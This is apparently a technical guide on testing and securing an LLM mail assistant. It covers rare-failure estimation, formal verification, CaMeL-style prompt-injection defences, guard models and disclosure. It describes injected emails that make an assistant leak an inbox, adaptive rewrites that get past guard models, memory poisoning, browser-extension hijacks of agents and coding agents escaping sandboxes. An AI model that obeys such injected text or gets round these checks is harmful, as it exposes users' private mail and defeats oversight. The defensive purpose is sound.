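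The correction fails if the altered model rarely writes the kinds of harmful answer the original would give. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a programming task on which importance sampling gave an estimate below 2% of the true failure rate. Their alternative to importance sampling is meant for developers who have trained a model to avoid a failure, such as comparing two secret values in a way that leaks information through timing. In that example, 2,000 runs usually contained no failures either before or after training, so a developer could not tell whether the training had helped.

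The method compares the model's token probabilities before and after the training, then pushes them in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. It uses about 1,000 labelled answers at that point to measure the failure rate and how fast it is changing, then extrapolates back to estimate the real model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. All the tests used short pieces of code and one model with 8 billion weights.

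Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not alter the model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause partly written answers, use the model's internal activity to judge which are heading towards a failure, and devote more of the remaining runs to those.

A company that rents its language model usually can't use the last three methods, because they need the model's internal activity or its full token probabilities. It could ask the supplier to run them, or use a version of the method from Jones and colleagues that needs only the model's answers. The company would send each test email 100 times, record how often the attack succeeds, and extrapolate from the emails where it succeeds most often. Jones and colleagues tried this version on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 answers per query, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query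 would succeed more often than not.

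## Proving security properties of code and of neural networks

A proof can cover every email an attacker could write, which no number of test runs can do. Suppose a mail parser reserves 256 bytes for the subject line and rejects any message with a longer subject before copying any of it. Any subject the parser does copy is at most 256 bytes long, so it can't overflow the reserved space. This argument covers every possible subject line because it depends only on the length.

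In formal verification, someone writes a specification, states as a theorem that the code meets it, and proves the theorem in small steps, all in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A program called a proof assistant checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that its 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that this rules out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, provided that the proof's assumptions are true. Other theorems cover integrity and confidentiality. On some processors, automatic tools also check the compiled program against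 the C code, so a backdoor inserted by a compiler, like Thompson's, should show up as a mismatch.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The hardware must work as described. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in the mathematical model, which leaves out timing, so it would not rule out an attack like Spectre.

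The proved properties may also fail to capture behaviour that users expect, as Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns. If the mail assistant ran on seL4, it could send a user's inbox to a stranger without violating any theorem about the kernel, because it has permission to read the inbox and send mail.

### AI-written proofs

The original seL4 verification took about 20 person-years and roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for every line of C. Proofs also need maintenance, which the software consultancy Tweag (2026) calls one of the biggest costs of formal proof because a small change to a data type can affect many proofs.

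Language models can now write many of these proofs. An earlier study with GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 51.67% of 660 theorems using a model with 7 billion weights, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports up to 77.6%. The theorem sets differ, so the results are not exactly comparable. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* had found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems built specifically for proving.

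People can use these proofs without trusting the model that wrote them, because the proof assistant checks every step. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) observes that people who are confident enough in proof-checking software have been happily letting language models write proofs. A reviewer still has to read the theorem, since a proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement. The reviewer should also search for commands such as "sorry", which tells Isabelle to accept a step without a proof. Zhang and colleagues count a proof as successful only if it contains no such commands.

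Routine proofs have probably become much cheaper. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports an agent that solved all 244 problems in a mathematics benchmark at $0.17 each, and 89.2% of a program verification benchmark. But these results don't show how much it would cost to verify a whole system. In the seL4 test, Zhang and colleagues gave their model each theorem with the relevant definitions and the lemmas people had already proved. Finding those lemmas and writing the specification were part of the original 20 person-years of work. The seL4 proofs have also been public for years, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

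### Bounding the output of a small network

Proof assistants work much less well on neural networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant. The parser proof was also easy partly because the length check and the copy each have a clear purpose, whereas a network has no meaningful parts to reason about separately, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2025).

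Researchers therefore use specialised programs called verifiers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states their task formally. Given a network $\Phi$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of unsafe outputs $\mathcal{S}$, the verifier tries to show that

$$\text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{X}, \quad \Phi(x') \notin \mathcal{S}.$$

For local robustness, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every input within a chosen distance of a given input, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every output that represents a different answer from the one for that input.

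Here is a network small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1$$

ReLU$(z)$ means $\max(0, z)$, as in the two-neuron spam classifier. Suppose the network's answer is "spam" whenever $y$ is positive. At $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, $h_1$ is 0.2, $h_2$ is 1.0 and $y$ is 0.8, so the answer is "spam". To find out whether small changes to $x$ could alter the answer, a verifier can use the simplest form of bound propagation, which calculates a range for each number in turn.

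| Quantity | Each input may vary by 0.1 | Each input may vary by 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| $h_1$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| $x_1 + x_2$, and so $h_2$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| $y$ | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.4 to 1.6 |

With changes of up to 0.1, $y$ stays positive, which proves that no such change alters the answer. With changes of up to 0.3, the calculated range includes negative numbers, so the calculation proves nothing, even though the true minimum of $y$ is 0.2 and the answer still doesn't change. The calculated bound of −0.4 is too low because it combines the smallest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.3$, with the largest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.9$, and no single input produces both.

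Better methods keep track of how the numbers depend on the same inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes one that stores each number as a central value plus a multiple of each allowed change. Another, called CROWN, bounds each ReLU with straight lines. When $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.4 and 0.8, $h_1$ is never above the line $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.4)$, so

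$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.4) = \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{4}{15}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where it equals 0. This is much better than −0.4 but just short of proving that $y$ is positive.

### Searching the on/off states

An exact method treats each ReLU as either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. In the example, $h_2$ is always on, so only $h_1$ needs splitting into two cases. If $h_1$ is on, then $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $h_1$ is off, then $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.4. Since $y$ is positive in both cases, the answer cannot change.

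Plain intervals can prove that this network's answer stays the same for input changes below 0.2, straight lines for changes below 0.3, and splitting for changes below 0.4. The true limit is 0.4, because a change of that size lets an attacker bring $x_2$, and with it $y$, down to zero. A large network's true limit is usually unknown, but a tester can bound it from below with a proof method and from above with a successful attack on the same input. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) runs both for every radius it certifies. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the verifier has a bug.

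Splitting every unit into on and off cases quickly becomes impractical. A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that avoids most of these patterns by splitting a unit only when necessary to settle the question. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard. A network can encode a logic puzzle so that some input produces a particular output if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

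The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. The best current verifiers calculate bounds first, then split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid analysing the network's internals. They make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, run the classifier on them and take the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much.

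Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$. Then the most probable answer stays the same for any change whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, not a network.

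The tester must estimate these probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25. The tester guesses the winning answer from a few copies, then draws 1,000 new copies, all of which give that answer. With 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.9931, and $R$ is about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all gave that answer, $R$ would rise only to 0.95. A tester who certifies 10,000 inputs this way should allow for about ten wrong certificates.

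The method works on a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. But the certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so the company would have to run the model many times on every input. The radius is also small. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.62 evenly across an image with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1 could alter each value by only 0.0016, less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

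### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems with the same time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven verifiers and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

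The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner proved all 18 properties for the largest, an image classifier. Size is only part of the difficulty. The main test of transformers, the kind of network behind language models, used two image classifiers with at most 76,000 weights. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties, each of which allowed every colour value to change by one brightness step out of 255.

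Another set used networks trained to make proofs easier. One of them classified 85% of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification would stay correct for only 60% when each pixel value could change by up to two steps. For a network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 58% and 35%. A company that wants provable robustness may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier.

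Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which had come second in 2025, and one for the winner. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other tool. ACT may have a better method, but the test's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that the test may not expose faulty verifiers. Vibecheck, which two people created with Claude Code in two months, came second without a recorded error. A good competition record is weaker evidence than a proof that a small, separate program can check, such as the seL4 proof, which Isabelle checks. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

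Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and different software may round differently. A proof that $y$ stays above zero by a tiny margin may therefore not hold on the company's own servers. The tester should check whether the proof accounts for rounding, and prefer properties that hold by a wider margin.

### What has been certified for language models

One set of competition problems is fairly similar to the mail assistant. Its designers generated variations of sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, by adding typos, changing words and rephrasing. A language model turned each variation into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each original sentence, the designers drew the smallest box around the points for its variations. Verifiers then had to determine whether a small classifier gave the right answer for every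 point in the box. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

These proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produces its numerical inputs. They apply only within a box, meaning a set range for each input, and an attacker's new wording could fall outside it. A counterexample found inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs are correct, but they don't show that the classifier handles every way of asking the question.

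Researchers have certified a few properties of language models themselves, mostly small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, by slightly changing the numbers that represent a prompt. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified the next token for 20 of 50 prompts. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because sampled attacks had broken some certificates at 1.5. The certificates are useful evidence, but they give less assurance than a proof because the factor was chosen by testing. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behaviour at GPT-2's scale, closing quotation marks, in a specially constructed version of the model.

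Bound propagation is fast on such models, but its bounds are loose. On parts of GPT-2, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) found that CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per calculation, while a more elaborate method took a median of 10 to 22 seconds. CROWN's errors add up because it assumes the worst case at each operation separately, much as the interval calculation allowed $x_1$ to be 0.3 and 0.9 at once.

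Smoothing scales better. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify language models' answers against changes such as synonym swaps. SmoothLLM applies it to jailbreaks by randomly altering characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a vote. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's original certificate requires that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. The newer paper's certificate requires only that the attack usually fails. Either condition may hold for the gibberish strings that automated attacks often produce. But an attack email that asks in plain English for the latest invoice would probably still work with several typos, so neither certificate would apply.

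Certificates can also cover training data. For classifiers, Levine and Feizi proposed dividing the examples into separate groups, training one model on each and taking a vote. Suppose the mail company trains 51 spam classifiers this way, and 40 of them classify a message as spam. Each poisoned example can affect only one classifier, so an attacker who adds 14 can change at most 14 votes, and the message is still classified as spam by at least 26 votes to 25. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives what it describes as the first such guarantees for generated text, including an agent's tool calls. A guarantee like this could be practical now for a spam filter, which takes little compute to train.

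### Which properties are worth proving

The mail assistant's users want it never to obey a stranger's email against their wishes. A verifier can't prove this because nobody can state it as a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. There are far too many inputs to list, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that proving a claim about every input is practical only when a rule or formula can describe the inputs. "All emails that try to mislead the assistant" has no such description. Proofs about tiny changes to known emails don't help much, because an attacker can write a completely new one.

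Proofs about neural networks can still be useful. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls what verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications", but even a narrow property can matter a great deal. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state properties that cover a range of real situations. One such property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

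Reluplex took from seconds to days on these problems and did not finish some of them. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Each counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to investigate. The proofs rule out particular bad advice across a continuous range of situations, which no simulator could test exhaustively. They cover only the networks, so they don't show that the sensors are accurate or that the pilot will turn in time.

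The small spam formula can have a useful property of this kind too. If its makers allow no negative weights, adding any word to any message can never lower its score, so padding a message with "invoice" doesn't help a spammer. The filter loses some accuracy, because it can no longer treat any word as a sign of genuine mail, and the spammer can still delete or replace suspicious words. The language model has no comparably simple property that would stop an injected instruction, so the company would do better to prove that the code around it never sends unapproved mail.

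## Limiting what a compromised model can do with ordinary code

Nobody can prove that the mail assistant's language model will ignore a stranger's instructions. Designers can assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and use conventional code to limit the effects of that text. Most of the remaining security questions are then about code, which testers know how to examine.

David C calls such controls deterministic safeguards, meaning they contain no language model. Without them, an attacker who injects an instruction could do as much damage as one with direct access to the model's tools. In the case of the mail assistant, the attacker could read the whole mailbox and send anything to anyone in the user's name. A tester can list these actions without running the model.

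One rule is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, the harness around an email assistant should switch off the search and send tools while a stranger's email is in the prompt. The assistant can still summarise the email, but it can't reply, because the same model would have to read the email and use the send tool.

### CaMeL on the mail assistant

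CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. Suppose the user writes, "Send Anna the file she asks for in her last email."

1. A planner model receives only that sentence and a list of tools. It writes a short program:

```
mail = latest_mail(sender = "Anna")
name = ask_reader("Which file does this email ask for?", mail)
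file = find_file(name)
send_mail(to = mail.sender, attachment = file)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program. At the second line it gives Anna's email to another model, the reader, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer as `name`, and the planner never sees it.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
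4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

When the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, a simple rule for the labels is

$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y), \qquad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

A text that combines Anna's email with a salary file has both as sources, so only people allowed to read both can receive it.

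Suppose Anna's email quotes a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to send the inbox to an outside address. The reader model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a strange file name, and no line of the program sends the inbox. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can't change which actions the program contains or the conditions for running them.

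The attacker can still influence the values that the actions use. If the reader returns "salaries", the interpreter will find the salary file. Only the labels and the policy protect against this. Anna is not one of the file's permitted readers, so the interpreter doesn't send it to her.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases for agents with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and mailboxes. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL aims to stop succeeded. The defended agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

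Other teams found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more with weaker models. In *AgentSys* (2026), an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks without attacks, and CaMeL cut that by more than half. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL gave the best overall protection but caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five. The planner has to write a working program before it receives any data, so a more capable planner should lose fewer tasks. A company should measure the loss with its own model and its own users' requests.

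Some requests don't fit the design. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her last email", the planner can't choose the actions until the email has been read.

CaMeL does not try to stop attacks that only change text. An injected instruction can still make the model that reads untrusted data write a false summary. If the policy allows a recipient to read two files, an attacker can also get the wrong one sent to them without breaking the policy.

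Information can also leak through side channels. If a plan fetches a web page only when an email mentions a merger, a request for the page tells its owner that the email mentions one, even though no text from the email has left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used errors that the attacker deliberately triggered.

All of this depends on correct labels. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but a user can paste in a stranger's text. If the mail parser accepts a forged sender address, the interpreter may also label the attacker's email as Anna's.

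### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL is an example of the fifth design.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
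| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model never sees the results of its actions, and chooses from a fixed list | Little, unless the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside text can't add or change tool calls after the model has made its plan | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A model reading one document can't affect how another model treats the next, and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
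| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text, and handles it only as a named variable | Control the text inside the variable |
| Code-then-execute | Outside text can't change the program that the model has written | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's original wording is gone when the model writes its answer | Influence the query that replaced the wording |

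The first pattern would remove most of the mail assistant's functions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend considering the second, fourth and fifth for this kind of product. They expect little loss of functionality because an assistant should rarely take new instructions from incoming mail. That is probably right for requests such as "tell my regular collaborators I'm on holiday", but too optimistic for users who want the assistant to work through requests in their inbox.

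The map-reduce pattern helps with part of the job. To collect this month's invoices, the harness can start a separate model for each attachment and accept only "invoice" or "not an invoice" from it. A malicious attachment can still cause its model to label it an invoice, but its sender could also have gotten a file included by attaching a real invoice.

### Systems from 2026

Foerster and colleagues, two of whom worked on CaMeL, adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has to cover every screen the agent might encounter, so the average plan grew from 52 lines on AgentDojo to 213. The agent achieved up to 57% of the performance of leading models that run without the restriction. Policies are also much harder to write, because a click at a given position might accept cookies or delete a file. An attacker could display a fake cookie notice that sends the program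 down a harmful branch of its plan.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which adds rules to an existing agent. One rule blocks outgoing mail once both untrusted input and sensitive data have reached the agent's context. All five attacks succeeded when the agent was only instructed not to leak data, and none succeeded with the rule in place. Five trials would be very weak evidence about a model, because the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 45%. The small sample matters less here because a reviewer can check the rule and the code that applies it.

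That rule would be hard to use in the mail assistant, where almost every session includes both a stranger's email and private mail. *Kairos* (2026) warns that labels passed through a planner's context often spread too far. CaMeL reduces the problem by labelling individual values instead of the whole conversation.

### Tests that work again

A unit test calls one small piece of code with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send an email without asking for approval when the address came from the user or the user's contacts and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the email. The tester can write the expected results for this policy in advance.

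| Source of the address | May the recipient read the content? | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | Yes | Send |
| User's request | No | Ask |
| Text of a stranger's email | Yes | Ask |
| Missing label | Yes | Ask |

The last row matters because developers forget to label values. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of FIDES, a related system, treats unlabeled values as trusted.

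Testers should also test actions that the policy must allow. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a banking agent that could pay only accounts on a list. The agent completed 79.7% of its tasks with the defence and 86.6% without it. The list caused part of this drop by blocking a user's payment to a new landlord and refund to a friend. An ordinary unit test would have found this error. A policy based on where the account numbers came from could have allowed both payments, since the user had supplied them.

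A fuzzer can test the interpreter by generating random programs in place of the planner's and random answers in place of the reader's. A separate script then recalculates the labels from the log and looks for any email that broke the policy. This is likely to find bugs such as a text function that returns a copy of a value without its label.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) used a simpler version of this idea, taking malicious tool calls directly from AgentDojo and sending them to the enforcement code. The result therefore barely depended on whether a model would have fallen for the attack. In 14 cases, the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task, so rules about action types couldn't separate them. Testers can use those cases to see where a policy also needs to check recipients or content.

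The information-flow rule is also well suited to proof. The theorem would be that the interpreter sends a value to a person only if that person is allowed to read all of the value's sources, whatever program the planner writes and whatever answers the reader gives. The proof assumes that the inputs are correctly labelled. The result of each operation can be read only by people who are allowed to read all of its inputs, so no step can give access to someone who should not have it. Because the theorem covers any text the models might produce, their size makes no difference.

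As stated, this theorem doesn't cover the merger example, where the leak comes from whether a step runs. To cover it, the interpreter would also have to apply a condition's label to every action that depends on that condition. That would block more legitimate actions and still wouldn't cover leaks through timing.

### What still needs tests with models and people

The tester still has to run the model to find out how often it sends Anna the wrong permitted file, leaves an important message out of a summary, or repeats an attacker's false claim. Measuring these failures requires repeated runs and judges, as in any other test of a language model.

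Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when a policy asks the user to approve actions, a tired or overloaded user may approve unsafe ones. Even a careful user may miss private data that an attacker has encoded in non-printing characters, and an email is harder to check through a voice interface than on a screen.

Code can improve what the user sees by removing non-printing characters and always displaying the full recipient list. Testers should attack that display too. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a flaw in the programming tool Cursor in which extra spaces pushed a malicious command out of view in the confirmation window. The company can test whether approval works in practice by mixing staged bad requests into a trial and counting how many the participants approve. It should also count all requests, because people who are asked for approval forty times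 a day learn to click "yes".

### Guard models

A guard model restricts the assistant less than a fixed plan does. The user can still say "do what Anna asks", and the company can add a guard without rebuilding the agent. A guard can also look for emails that try to distort a summary, which the label check can't recognise. Anthropic's probes, which are one kind of guard, cut a strong attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to about a fifth.

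But guards don't always keep more functions usable. Two that Ma and colleagues tested, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, and ROPE, which tracks where values come from, lowered it by at most 7 percentage points.

A guard is also a learned component, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past it. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. The table gives the share of attack cases that succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

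| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard (guard model) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (guard model) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (guard model) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (rules plus a model that judges instructions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the increase for PIGuard was only from 0% to 4.6%. A current model would probably do even better. In both cases, though, PIGuard had looked perfect against the fixed attacks.

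On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request fully specified the task, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list. An injected instruction can look like one more item on the list, so the guard has little to detect. This weakens the main argument for guards, because these are the tasks that a fixed plan can't handle.

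Deterministic defences also need adaptive tests, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that most have been tested only against fixed attacks. They attacked Progent through its one learned part, a language model that writes and updates the rules. Their injected text described the malicious action as routine and already authorised. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 25.8% without Progent. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one small model and one handwritten attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

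For the mail assistant, code should decide whether an email may be sent, and a guard can screen the text that the code has to let through. Testers should attack the guard and the assistant together, since wording that works on one may fail on the other. The company should log every blocked tool call. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so blocked calls can give an early warning.

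### The July 2026 attacks

Researchers published several working attacks on agents in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four pieces of research in about ten days. The table includes attacks from that article and Adversa AI's digest, each with a test that could have found the flaw.

| Target | What went wrong | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start a built-in task, such as reading Gmail | Send a fake click and check that nothing starts |
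| ChatGPT's Agent Builder | A phishing link created an agent with access to the victim's connected accounts and with approvals off | Run the standard web test for forged requests |
| AWS Kiro, a programming tool | Hidden text on a web page made the agent rewrite the file that controls which programs Kiro starts | Have a fake model request a change to that file |
| Agents with long-term memory | Injected text made an agent save false information | Check that saved values keep their labels |

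Only the last two rows fit Adversa AI's claim that the entry point was always content the agent read, not code the attacker ran. In the first two rows, the Chrome attack needed six lines of code in another extension, and the Agent Builder attack used a forged web request. Neither had to fool a language model, so a red team that attacked only the model would have missed both.

Kiro's approval step also failed. The user had approved only fetching a web page. A warning sometimes appeared, but Kiro reloaded the altered file whatever the user answered, according to Hyrax (2026). A unit test that answers "no" would have exposed this. Amazon fixed the flaw in April, before the details became public. Adversa AI also lists research on seven sandbox escapes by coding agents. The agents usually wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, and rarely broke the sandbox itself. A policy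 therefore has to cover files that other programs will execute, even if writing them looks harmless.

The memory attacks are the most relevant to the mail assistant. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes MEMGHOST, an attack that secretly plants false information in the memory of personal agents. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data in 49% of cases. If the mail assistant saves a value without its labels, the planner in a later session may treat a stranger's claim as something the user said. Testers should therefore plant an email in one session and make the request that depends on it in a later one.

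Similar flaws appeared after July. In September, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that one browser extension could take over AI features in five products. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described an extension that could control Claude's website and use a feature called Dispatch to run code on the user's computer or another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features also let the web control an agent on the user's machine.

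The rule about dropping privileges applies to these commands as well as to emails. If any browser extension could have sent a command, that command should carry no more privileges than a browser extension has. Testers should list every route by which a command can reach the agent, then try a forbidden action from the least trusted program that can use each route.

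## Reporting, fixing and retesting a flaw

Suppose tests of the mail assistant find two flaws. The mail parser overflows when a subject line is longer than 256 bytes. When a stranger's email contains a certain paragraph, the language model forwards the user's latest invoice to an outside address in 12 of 100 runs. The tester has to report each flaw to someone who can fix it, then check the fix.

### The parser flaw, from report to patch

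If the parser is a library that many companies use, the report goes to the library's maker. Mosk describes the usual steps. The finder contacts the maker directly or goes through a bug bounty or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and commonly allows 90 days for a fix before publishing details. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called issuers here, to assign CVE numbers. Large software makers such as Microsoft and Google are issuers for their own products. An issuer typically reserves a number when it accepts the report or confirms the flaw, and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, usually along with a fix. If the maker doesn't respond, the finder can get a number from an independent issuer and publish anyway.

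*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that CVE and CWE describe the flaw at different levels. If 100 computers run the parser, the flaw has 100 instances but only one CVE entry, which names the product and the affected versions. The CWE entry, here CWE-120, describes the general mistake of copying data without checking its size, which thousands of other flaws share. A company can tell at once whether it has the flaw by comparing the version it runs with the CVE entry. Whether a flaw has a CVE number also largely determines whether people fix it. US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and readers usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number.

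The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is

$$\min\big(10,\; 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \cdot AV \cdot AC \cdot PR \cdot UI\big),$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four numbers are higher the easier the attack is. Anyone can email the parser over the network (0.85), without special conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without the user doing anything (0.85). If a successful attacker gains full control of the parser, the two parts come to 5.87 and 3.89, and the score is 9.8.

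This number describes how bad the flaw could be, not how likely an attack is. Scorers also disagree, as they did over EchoLeak.

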